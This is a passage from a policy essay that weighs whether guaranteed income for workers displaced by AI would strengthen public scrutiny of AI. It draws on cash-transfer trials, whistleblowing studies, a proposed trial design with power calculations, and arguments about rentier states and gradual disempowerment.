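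If an occupation disappears, some of its workers may go ten years without regular work. In that time they could lose touch with former colleagues, and their union might close. A three-year trial in which most people have jobs cannot measure that loss, so its results could make a payment look better at preserving civic life than it is.

### Scattered recipients and whole towns

The OpenResearch team deliberately kept its recipients apart. According to *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, it enrolled no more than two households in any census block and 20 in any census tract, an area of a few thousand people, and it sent its invitations in six waves over eight months. This reduced the risk that recipients would change the control group's behavior, but it also gave them almost no chance to meet, compare experiences or make demands together. Finland also spread its recipients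 across the whole country, and it paid only about 1% of the unemployed people who qualified.

AI could displace everybody in a call center or claims office at once. Former coworkers already know how to reach each other, and if the state paid all of them, they would share an interest in its later decisions. This would probably increase civic engagement. Payments to whole communities preceded higher turnout in Alaska and Maricá. In Azzollini's survey data, the voting gap between people who have been unemployed and those who haven't is smaller in regions where many are out of work.

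But a shared loss does not always lead people to organize. In Marienthal, a much poorer place, nearly everyone lost work together and the political organizations shrank. Displaced office workers could have trouble organizing because many work from home, and those with colleagues in other states may not know who else lost a job.

### Who pays

Non-profit organizations paid OpenResearch's recipients, whereas a government would most likely pay a guaranteed income to displaced workers. If the political response depends on connecting the money with public officials, the American trial understates the effect of a state program. OpenResearch similarly notes that layoffs during downturns have changed people's political views, and suggests that this happens because people blame the government, not because their income falls. Unlike OpenResearch's recipients, displaced workers could have somebody to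 blame for the layoff and somebody to credit for the payment.

The Finnish result is the better guide to a state program, but it may not transfer to the United States. Hirvonen and colleagues note that Finns attach little stigma to benefits and that Finnish parties broadly agree about the welfare state. They think Americans might react in a more polarized way. Polarization could raise turnout by making the payment an election issue, or lower it by making recipients ashamed to be seen as dependents. A state payment would therefore probably raise turnout in a country like Finland, but its effect in the United States is uncertain.

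No trial has tested giving displaced workers payments that they know come from AI companies. These workers might see the money as compensation they had won, or as an attempt to keep them quiet.

### Pilots for displaced workers in 2026

Trials that enrolled displaced workers would show the combined effect of these differences, but very few exist. The closest is the AI Dividend, which two American non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, launched in 2026. It pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 people who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) reposted the announcement under a headline objecting that the program was not a "basic income" by BIEN's definition. The organizers started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for a year. They hope to distribute $3 million in 2026, enough for 250 people, by pressing AI companies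 to contribute.

In *Laid Off by AI?*, de Boer writes that the program is for people such as call center staff, copywriters and journalists, and that its organizers plan to follow them through 2027. Moneywise reports that the program combines cash with retraining and collects data on how the money helps people move forward. That data may be useful for improving the program, but researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of the cash from the effect of the training. With 50 recipients, they also could not reliably detect a change in voter turnout smaller than about 20 percentage points, even with an unlimited control group.

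Other recent pilots come close to covering displaced workers but did not select participants on that basis. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, 100 low-income gig workers and entrepreneurs received $528 a month for two years, according to Shaw's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*. The researchers studied spending, business activity, health and well-being, according to Poverty Solutions' *Guaranteed Income to Grow Ann Arbor*. The Google-funded Bay Area pilots have drawn attention because of AI, but the recipient Marketplace profiled was a community college student supporting her toddler, mother and sister.

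None of these programs appears to measure voting, contact with officials or any other civic act. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* recommends cash for people who are between jobs and cites results on work and training. In Baltimore, for example, monthly cash more than doubled the share of young parents applying for further education or job training. The report also predicts that helping people at such moments "will only increase their civic participation", but cites no measurement of it.

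Larger efforts for displaced workers mostly offer or propose training, insurance or longer unemployment benefits instead of a guaranteed income. RAISE US, a non-profit co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, has more than $500 million for education and training and is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners. Raimondo says the aim is partly to protect democracy from mass unemployment, which would be a good reason to record whether participants vote. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes insurance for workers disrupted by AI. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would let laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as now, after a sharp rise in unemployment,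 according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). If governments choose longer unemployment benefits, the Brazilian study of such benefits will be a better guide to the civic effects than the guaranteed income trials.

Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports that the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, while perhaps as many new ones appear. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that basic income deserves serious consideration, and the digital minister has suggested that it could cushion the disruption. Neither statement included plans for a trial.

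### A trial that would settle more of it

A better trial would enroll people as they lose their jobs. Deciding who lost a job to AI is hard, because employers have reasons to blame AI or deny its role. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* mentions that the video game company Epic Games took care to say that AI was not behind its layoffs of more than 1,000 people. Researchers could avoid the problem by enrolling everyone who loses a job in a large layoff and whose work AI can partly do, and recording the employer's explanation.

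The state would pay all three groups without requiring them to look for work. One group would get $1,000 a month for three years on top of ordinary unemployment benefits. A second would get 60% of their old wage, or $3,000 for somebody who had earned $5,000, with any unemployment benefits counted toward that sum. The control group would get only ordinary benefits. Official records would also allow a comparison, at almost no cost, with coworkers who kept their jobs, to show whether a payment keeps people as active as they were or only reduces the decline.

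The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups of equal size, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *d*²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two turnout rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If 63% of the control group voted and 65% of recipients did, *n* would be about 9,000, nine times the number of recipients in the OpenResearch study.

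Researchers could reduce that number by adjusting for past voting, since mid-career workers have long voting records. If past voting explained 40% of the variation in turnout, each group would need only 5,400 people. If researchers could also draw a very large control group from unemployment records, each paid group would need only about 2,700. Paying 2,700 people $1,000 a month for three years would cost $97 million. Paying them 60% of their old wages would cost up to $292 million, so a government with less money should start with the flat payment.

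Testing the effects of scale would take more people. The government would have to pay everybody in some layoffs and nobody in others, and people from the same workplace tend to behave alike, so each additional person provides less information. With 50 people per layoff and a correlation in voting of 0.01 between coworkers, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.01, or about 1.5. A trial of the flat payment would then need about 4,000 recipients and cost about $145 million.

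Researchers should measure turnout from official records for several elections before and after the layoff. For activity between elections, they could use lists of people who spoke at council meetings or commented on proposed rules. A trial with 2,700 recipients could detect changes even in rare activities. For example, it would have almost a 90% chance of detecting the change if the payment doubled the share of people who became regular speakers at hearings, from one in 200 in the control group to one in 100. Surveys could also measure things no trial has measured so far, such as whether people know who regulates AI where they live and whether they have complained about an AI system.

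OpenResearch enrolled people over 12 months and paid everyone $50 a month until the random draw, partly to learn who was likely to drop out. That wait would not suit displaced workers, who may lose touch with colleagues and fall behind on bills during those months, so their draw should happen within weeks. Voting records would still show how active participants were beforehand.

Congress already has a proposal for a trial of about the right size. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman's Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Act of 2025 would enroll 20,000 Americans for three years, 10,000 of them as controls, according to *Three-Year Guaranteed Income Pilot Program for 20,000 Americans* (Kanapi, 2025). The monthly payment would equal the local rent for a two-bedroom home or an amount set by the health secretary. With two groups of 10,000, researchers could detect a two-point change in turnout, even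 without adjusting for past voting, if they linked participants to voting records. But if only a tenth of the participants were displaced workers, the smallest change researchers could reliably detect among them would be about six points.

Wyden's bill could allow a cheaper test, because voting records already exist and the government would be paying the benefits anyway. If Congress passed the bill and unemployment rose enough to trigger the longer benefits, researchers could compare the voting records of people whose benefits ran out just before the change with those of people who qualified for the extra weeks, much as the economists in Brazil used an eligibility cutoff. This would answer only part of the question, because the longer benefits come with job-search rules.

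## How income support could strengthen public scrutiny of AI

In 2026, public scrutiny of AI ranged from answering a poll, which takes a few minutes, to suing a company or exposing an employer, which can use up a person's savings or end their career. Income support is more likely to matter for the forms of scrutiny that carry these risks.

Polls reach more of the public than other forms of scrutiny. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of US adults held this view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Politicians can learn from such results that restrictions would be popular, but respondents need not know anything about a particular company, and no official has to answer them.

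In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center after residents filled public meetings to object to its use of water and power. But the people who speak at local meetings are not typical of their towns. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) matched speakers at planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts with voter records and found that they were more likely than other voters to be older, male, homeowners and longtime residents. A 25-year-old renter who has lost a customer service job has few of these traits.

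People can also comment on policies a government is preparing. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, many of them from companies and trade groups. Others go to court. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and the company also faces more than a dozen private suits. The families behind the private suits lack the salaries, staff and power to demand documents that attorneys general have.

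Employees of AI companies know the most about how AI is developed, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could slow automated AI development. These employees still worked in the industry, so AI had not displaced them.

### The argument and its premises

The case for income support as an aid to scrutiny runs like this:

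1. Scrutinizing AI takes time, information, independence, channels and motive.
2. A secure income gives people some of these.
3. People who gain them will use them to scrutinize AI.
4. So income support would strengthen public scrutiny of AI.

The first premise is sound, but it makes the conclusion harder to support. If someone needs all five, having more of one helps little while another is missing. A laid-off claims handler with free days and a steady income still cannot judge an insurer's AI system if the insurer keeps the system's error rates secret.

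The second premise is partly true. Displaced workers already have time, and a payment that didn't require them to look for work would let them keep more of it. Unemployed Finns who received the basic income felt more able to influence society, which is part of what motivates people to scrutinize AI. However, cash does not give people information about AI or channels for raising concerns.

The trials give little support to the third premise. Apart from a possible rise in voter turnout in Finland, researchers detected no increase in political activity or volunteering. If guaranteed income worked only by giving people more time and energy for public life, the case that it strengthens scrutiny of AI would be weak.

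Financial independence could also help people who already have the knowledge and the wish to speak, but keep quiet because somebody could punish them for it. A secure income would make it safer for them to speak, without needing to create new interest in politics. The trials could hardly have detected this effect, because none of the eight political acts that the OpenResearch team counted involves confronting an employer or anyone else who controls the participant's income.

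### The republican case for basic income

Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US party, see independence as central to freedom. Philip Pettit, its best-known living exponent, defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. A warehouse worker with a kind manager may never be threatened, but she still has reason to watch what she says if the manager could dismiss her on a whim and she could not pay the rent without the job. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

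Pettit applied the idea to income in *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007). When many people are looking for work and few employers are hiring, workers with no other means of support have to put up with petty abuse, because leaving would be worse. A basic income would let them leave. Pettit insists that people must have the income as a right, because if it depended on a benefactor's goodwill, they would be under the benefactor's power instead of the employer's. If AI makes jobs scarce, employers gain the kind of power that Pettit describes.

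In *Basic Income* (2017), Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght argue for a similar policy from a different idea of freedom. They want people to have real freedom, meaning both the legal right and the means to do what they might want to do. A basic income comes without duties and people keep it when they earn, so they can turn down a bad job or take one that pays little but seems worthwhile. The ability to take low-paid work matters for scrutiny of AI because reporting for a local newspaper or working for a small watchdog group pays badly.

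These are arguments about what people are owed, and they would hold even if nobody with a basic income ever criticized anyone. But they also suggest that people who become more secure will defer less to those they used to depend on. Two randomized studies in poor countries come close to testing this prediction.

### Water tanks in Brazil

In the dry northeast of Brazil, rural families often turn to local politicians for water, medicine or a doctor's appointment. Many politicians help in exchange for political support, an arrangement that political scientists call clientelism. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) report in *Vulnerability and Clientelism* that 21% of respondents asked a candidate for a private favor in 2012, an election year, and that politicians granted about half of the requests. Nearly half of respondents also publicly declared support for a candidate, for example with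 a flag on the house, and people did so more often where the drought was worse.

The researchers made some of these families less vulnerable by having cisterns built for them. Each cistern cost about $1,000 and held up to 16,000 liters of rain from the roof or water from a truck. The sample was 1,308 households without piped water, in 425 clusters of neighbors across 40 municipalities. The researchers randomly chose 189 clusters whose households would get cisterns from January 2012, and used the other 236 as controls. A Brazilian non-profit built the cisterns with money from a foreign development agency, and local politicians had no say in who got one.

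About 18% of the control group asked a politician for a private favor in a given year, and the offer of a cistern cut that share by 3.0 percentage points. Excluding requests for water, the drop was still 2.7 points, so families were not simply making fewer requests for water. Nearly all of the change came from people who had talked with a local politician at least once a month before the campaign began, the group most likely to be trading support for favors. Among these people, 28.5% of the control group asked for something, and the share was 10.9 points lower for those offered a cistern. Requests did not detectably change among everyone else.

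Brazilian authorities assign each voter to a particular electronic voting machine and publish the count for each one, so the researchers could compare votes on machines in the same polling place that served different numbers of families assigned a cistern. For every ten people in those families, the sitting mayor lost about one vote and the challengers gained about one.

That result is less certain than the one on requests. The estimate is 0.101 votes lost per person with a standard error of 0.058, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.21 votes to a gain of 0.01. Using a method better suited to a sample of only 21 municipalities, the researchers found a 4% probability of so large a result by chance. By late 2012, a fifth of control households had obtained a cistern from somewhere else and a third of the families assigned one were still waiting, so having a cistern probably had about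 twice the effect of being assigned one.

Cistern families did not rate their mayor as less honest or less competent, which suggests that the main change was that they no longer needed the mayor's help. Other researchers later reproduced the results but questioned the analysis of people in frequent contact with politicians, arguing that it depended on how the study defined that group. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues reply in *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* that the pattern holds under a stricter definition.

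The most sobering result for public scrutiny is that the cisterns did not lead more people to request public goods, such as a better clinic, road or school. Only 2.7% of the control group had made such a request. Turnout did not change either, though voting is compulsory in Brazil. The security the cisterns provided did make people less likely to ask for favors, and perhaps freer in how they voted.

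### Grants in Uganda

Because Uganda's government gave the money itself, the Ugandan study tests whether people feel obliged to reward whoever pays them. In 2006 the government invited groups of poor young adults in the north to propose small businesses, such as tailoring or carpentry. It received more eligible proposals than it could fund, so in 2008 researchers randomly chose 265 of 535 groups for funding. The grants averaged $382 per member, about a year's income for the typical applicant, and nobody monitored how the groups spent them. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017) report in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* that four years later, members of funded groups earned 38% more than the control group and worked 17% more hours.

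Recipients gave less support to President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, and the ruling party, although the researchers had expected them to reward both. In the control group, 88% said they had voted for the president or supported him in the 2011 election, and the share among recipients was four points lower. The table shows the effects on support for the opposition, with standard errors in brackets.

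| Opposition support | Control group | Effect of the grant (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for or supported it in 2011 | 12% | +4 (1.8) |
| Worked to get it elected | 4% | +3 (1.1) |
| Belonged to an opposition party | 5% | +2 (1.3) |
| Felt close to an opposition party | 10% | +3 (1.6) |
| Liked an opposition party | 36% | +3 (2.3) |
| Would vote for it tomorrow | 17% | +1 (2.0) |

Blattman and his coauthors suggest that the grants freed people to act on opinions they already held. A tailor with her own sewing machine has less reason to keep her sympathy for the opposition private than someone who hopes for a government job or for cash at election time. They point out in support that actions changed more than preferences. The table supports this only roughly, since the share who felt close to the opposition rose by as much as the share who worked for it.

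Other findings count against the explanation, or at least complicate it. Recipients reported more ties to powerful patrons, not fewer. Adjusting for people's income in 2012 removed only about a quarter of the rise in opposition support, so most of the rise came from something else, or from aspects of income that the survey missed. In the journal version of the study, Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018) wrote that recipients had "slightly increased" their campaigning and voting for the opposition. As further explanations, they suggested that recipients may not have known whom to thank, or may have influenced one another in their groups.

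The evidence is also fragile. The researchers had not named politics among their main outcomes in advance, and the four-point fall in the president's support is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the seven related measures they tested. The answers come from interviews in a country where people might hesitate to admit opposing the president. The researchers also had more trouble finding members of the control group, and the results change under some assumptions about the missing people. The study does rule out fairly well that the grants made people much more loyal to the ruling party.

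As in Brazil, recipients were about as politically active overall as the control group. Around 91% of the control group had voted, and recipients voted at the same rate. The measure closest to public scrutiny was whether people had reported malpractice during the campaign. In the control group, 10% had, and the estimate for recipients was two percentage points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

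### Support that nobody can take back

A government can stop a monthly payment, but a politician cannot take back a cistern, and Uganda's government could not recover a grant that a group had already spent on tools. Critics' main reply to the republican case is that this power could lead workers who no longer fear an employer to fear the state that pays them.

Pettit accepts that a state can dominate people just as an employer can. In Pettit's theory, state power is compatible with freedom only if citizens control it together and each can contest its decisions. A basic income passes that test if the law fixes the amount and no official can withhold it from a particular person. Supporters of universal payments can add that officials can't threaten to stop someone's payment if they don't decide who receives one. This defense is weaker for a guaranteed income limited to workers displaced by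 AI, because officials would have to decide who had lost a job to AI. A legislature could also still cut everyone's payment at once.

The Brazilian and Ugandan results therefore support the limited conclusion that assets people own outright can make them less dependent on the powerful. Whether regular payments do the same depends on how hard they are to interrupt.

### Speaking out at work

Employees see problems with AI systems that voters and regulators do not. A call-center agent hears an AI system give customers wrong answers, and a nurse knows how often staff have to override an automated alert. Whether they tell anyone outside their workplace depends partly on what they stand to lose. Researchers have evidence on this from unemployment benefits, which reduce the cost of being fired.

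Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits and found that employees then filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The complaints also led to more violations and penalties, so the increase was not just in frivolous complaints. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, which is consistent with fear having kept people quiet. Another version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if whistleblowers never lost their jobs. That figure is rough because it extrapolates from the response to benefits.

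Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied how a cut in unemployment benefits affected sexual harassment charges. Each year, at least one American worker in 28 says in anonymous surveys that they were sexually harassed, but only one in 11,000 files a formal charge with the responsible federal agency, or about one charge for every 390 workers harassed. In 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from about $14,000 in total to $7,000. Afterward, the share of harassment charges that the agency judged to have merit rose by seven percentage points relative to other states, an increase of more than 30%.

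Dahl and Knepper interpret a higher share of valid complaints as a sign that some victims are staying silent. They reason that victims file a charge only when the harassment is bad enough to justify the risk of dismissal. When dismissal costs workers more, people with less severe cases stop filing, and the remaining cases are stronger on average. Suppose 100 people used to file and 22 of their charges had merit. If the share rose to 29% because only 62 people now filed, 18 charges would have merit, and four people with valid cases would have kept quiet. The inference is indirect, because managers might also have behaved worse once their staff had less to fall back on, which would make the average charge more serious even if victims were as willing to file as before.

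Workers who expect income support may also be more willing to act collectively. Equitable Growth's *Labor organizations and Unemployment Insurance* reports on a survey of 2,662 essential workers in April and May 2020. Those most confident of getting unemployment benefits if they had to quit for health or safety reasons were about twice as likely as the least confident to be interested in striking or joining a worker organization over safety. They were also less likely to name fear of losing their job as an obstacle. This is a correlation between two attitudes, and a generally confident person might score high on both.

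All of this evidence concerns money that people get because they lose a job. A guaranteed income also arrives while they have one, which changes the calculation. For example, a worker might earn $5,000 a month and be able to get $1,500 in unemployment benefits after losing the job.

| Monthly income | In the job | After dismissal | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benefits | $5,000 | $1,500 | 70% |
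| With a guaranteed income of $1,000 | $6,000 | $2,500 | 58% |
| With unemployment benefits raised by $1,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | 50% |

The guaranteed income leaves the loss at $3,500, although it makes the loss easier to bear and may let the worker build up savings. Raising unemployment benefits cuts the loss to $2,500, and the government pays only when someone is out of work. For the same public spending, better unemployment insurance probably protects an outspoken employee more.

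Unemployment insurance gives limited protection to workers who criticize their employers. American workers normally cannot claim it if they quit or are fired for misconduct, and Equitable Growth notes that firms have a financial reason to contest claims. An engineer who resigns rather than work on a surveillance system would usually get nothing. An unconditional payment would continue whatever the employer said about the departure. But if the government limited the payment to people displaced by AI, workers who resigned in protest or were fired for talking to a reporter would not qualify. Such a program could still help displaced workers speak about their former employers, because some severance agreements forbid criticism of the company, and a person with another income can better afford to refuse those terms.

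### Which AI workers a payment would free

The people who know most about how companies develop advanced AI are among the best-paid employees in the world, and $1,000 a month would hardly affect their decisions. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lasting promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares were worth about 85% of his family's net worth. No plausible guaranteed income would make up for a loss that large. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

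Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after court decisions increased these rewards. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by the same researchers, puts the expected reward at about $140,000. A guaranteed income of $1,000 a month would take almost 12 years to pay as much. A similar reward for reporting dangerous AI practices would cost far less than a payment to everyone, but it would help only people with something to report, and only if a court or agency recognized the wrongdoing.

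Legal protection against retaliation is another option. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially after US states barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires whistleblower protections at large AI developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

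A modest guaranteed income would most help lower-paid workers at companies that use AI, such as call-center agents, nurses, and contractors who label data or review model output. It would therefore help the public learn more about how employers and agencies use AI than about how laboratories build it. AI is also likely to displace these workers, and what they know about a system goes out of date once they leave.

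### What cash does not supply

Recipients cannot buy an AI developer's internal test results, but governments can require companies to publish them. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Most people will still need someone to explain what the published documents mean.

Complaints also need an agency that can receive them and act on them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is short of resources and relies heavily on tips from employees. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, analyzed more than a million tips to OSHA and report that tips set off about 22% of its inspections. Unemployment benefits could raise the number of complaints partly because OSHA could receive them and issue fines. No federal agency has a comparable duty to inspect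 AI systems. An agent who reports a dangerous chatbot may have to choose among a consumer agency, a state attorney general and a newspaper, and may get no reply from any of them.

Outside inspection can also reduce dependence directly. In *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (2023), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues found that when the Brazilian government audited randomly chosen municipalities, politicians gave out fewer campaign handouts and citizens asked them for fewer favors. The audits changed behavior in the same direction as the cisterns did, without anyone having to make families more secure. Paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month costs $12 million a year, which would employ about 60 technical inspectors at $200,000 each. If a government's only aim were to check AI companies, it would do better to hire the inspectors. The case for a guaranteed income has to rest mainly on what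 it does for recipients' lives, with any gain in scrutiny as an added benefit.

Public scrutiny of AI also needs organizations that turn concern into pressure. A single complaint is easy to ignore, so someone has to collect complaints, find the pattern and keep pressing after news coverage fades. Unions do this at work, and they also help people get income support, which makes speaking out safer. In 2018, 53% of unemployed Americans who had held union jobs applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 24% of others. Equitable Growth found that a gap of 19 percentage points remained after adjusting for differences between the workers, their jobs and their states. Displaced workers may lose union help along with their jobs.

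Recipients might fund new organizations themselves. In the German trial, recipients increased their giving by about €97 every six months. If a million people did the same, charities would gain about €194 million a year. But if 1% of that money went to groups that monitor AI, those groups would share less than €2 million.

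## How dependence on payments could weaken public scrutiny of AI

People who live on a payment lack the leverage of workers, who can strike or leave for another job and whose wages provide governments with tax revenue. Critics of replacing wages with payments give four reasons why the public might do less to check AI companies and governments. Governments and firms that need few workers could stop listening to the public. People who pay little tax could lose interest in how officials spend public money. Recipients could reward whoever pays them, and they could spend their political effort defending the payment.

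Researchers have tested the claim about rewards many times, mostly in poorer countries. No guaranteed income trial so far could have tested the other three, because recipients lived in economies that still depended on human work, most kept paying taxes, and their payments were due to stop on a set date whatever they did politically.

### Governments and firms that need few workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people's interests. People steer them deliberately by voting, shopping and striking, and neither can run without people's work. Pay for labor has made up about 60% of US output for more than a century. Governments tax that pay, and they rely on soldiers, police officers and clerks who might refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm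 to itself. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less reason to fear what citizens did between them, and AI surveillance could help the authorities stop protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live well on shares, redistribution or a universal basic income while their influence over the economy shrinks, which they call relative disempowerment. They do not blame the payments for this loss, and stopping the payments would not restore people's influence. But rising incomes could hide the loss until it was too late to reverse.

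Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of oil. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money or could remove them from power. A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people's work, no longer has the financial reason. Governments that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of public revenue that comes from companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

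Drago and Laine also doubt that governments would pay for a universal basic income, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund one might fall behind rivals that did not. Whether it fell behind would depend on how much the tax slowed the companies, which nobody knows yet.

Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity in such states to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply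 that rulers could take the benefits back once the threat passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat permanently. Oman is the more relevant case for public scrutiny because its people gained health and schooling but not the power to dismiss their ruler.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that it does, after comparing countries with and without oil. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, notes that Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011 with a study that followed countries over time and concluded that natural resources do not cause authoritarianism. Similarly, the apparent harm of unemployment to voting shrank once researchers followed the same people over time. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered in 2014 that the harm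 from oil appears only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue that foreign companies had kept until then. If they are right, the harm depends on how much of the money goes directly to the state. A government that taxed AI companies heavily to pay its citizens would then resemble an oil state more closely than a government that left the profits alone would.

The countries most likely to pay displaced workers are already democracies. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with capable officials, working courts and an attentive press for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept the example but think few countries could copy it, especially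 while political freedom is declining worldwide.

Retired people have political influence without working. Parties court them, and American research found that Social Security made its poorer recipients more politically active. But governments fund pensions largely from younger people's wages, so retirees' influence is a poor guide to a country where hardly anyone earns a wage.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. AI has improved quickly enough to make that assumption reasonable for now. The scenarios also require employers and governments to replace people almost everywhere, a separate step that has not happened yet. If AI displaced a tenth of workers, the government would still depend on the taxes and cooperation of the rest. But the displaced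 workers could no longer strike and would need allies who could.

### People who pay little tax

Many historians trace elected parliaments to rulers who needed tax and had to give taxpayers a say in return. Individuals may likewise watch public money more closely when they think of it as theirs. If displaced workers paid little tax and companies funded the state, fewer people might care what officials did with the money. Several experiments have tested whether taxation makes people more watchful. Two large ones, in Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, found that it does in some ways, though neither involved a guaranteed income.

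Laura Paler ran the Indonesian experiment in 2010 in Blora, an oil- and gas-rich district of Java, during the three months before an election for district head. Canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages, paid them for their time, and used money on a board to explain the district's budget. Participants in the windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah, about $1, and kept it all. The canvasser then laid out another 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person, with 8,000 from central government transfers, natural resources and similar sources. Participants in the tax group earned 14,000 rupiah and handed over 4,000 as a simulated tax, which the canvasser put on the board beside 6,000 from other sources. Both groups therefore kept 10,000 rupiah and saw a budget of the same size.

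People in the tax group were five percentage points more likely to say they were willing to monitor the budget, and six points more likely to use a postcard from the campaign to signal dissatisfaction to the incumbent. They were no more likely to take part in politics overall. Paler concludes that the exercise made people feel the budget belonged to them by raising the share they thought came from taxes.

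These effects are modest for the size of the sample. If about half of each group had been willing to monitor the budget, the 95% interval around the five-point gain would run from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. Another team reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications. Participants paid the tax only once, out of money they had received minutes earlier, so the experiment may understate the effect of paying real taxes for years, or it may measure a more fleeting effect.

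Paler also told half of the participants in each group that only about 30% of the district's budget went directly to programs and services for citizens. This raised the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed by 44 percentage points. The effect was about as large in the windfall group, and the information moved that group to act at least as much as the tax group. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013), the published version of the study, reports that the windfall group cared just as much about misused money as the tax group. The windfall group was less inclined to look for information but reacted just as strongly when given it. If people on a guaranteed income behaved the same way, auditors and reporters would matter more, because recipients would be less likely to ask questions themselves.

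The Congolese experiment used a real tax. In 2016 the provincial government began its first citywide effort to collect property tax from ordinary residents of the city of Kananga, and it randomized the order in which collectors reached the city's 356 neighborhoods. Collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the neighborhoods they visited, the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

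*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) measured how many people attended the government's town hall meetings or submitted written evaluations of its work. People in taxed neighborhoods were about five percentage points more likely to do either, a 31% rise that implies an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in transport and lost time. Weigel measured participation about eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

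Participation was associated with being on the tax register, and people who had paid the tax did not participate more than those who had not. Weigel therefore thinks bargaining is the best explanation, because people who have not yet paid can demand something in return for paying. One resident asked why people should pay when the government did nothing about the erosion threatening their neighborhoods. Residents also came to see the government as more capable, which may have made engaging with it seem more worthwhile.

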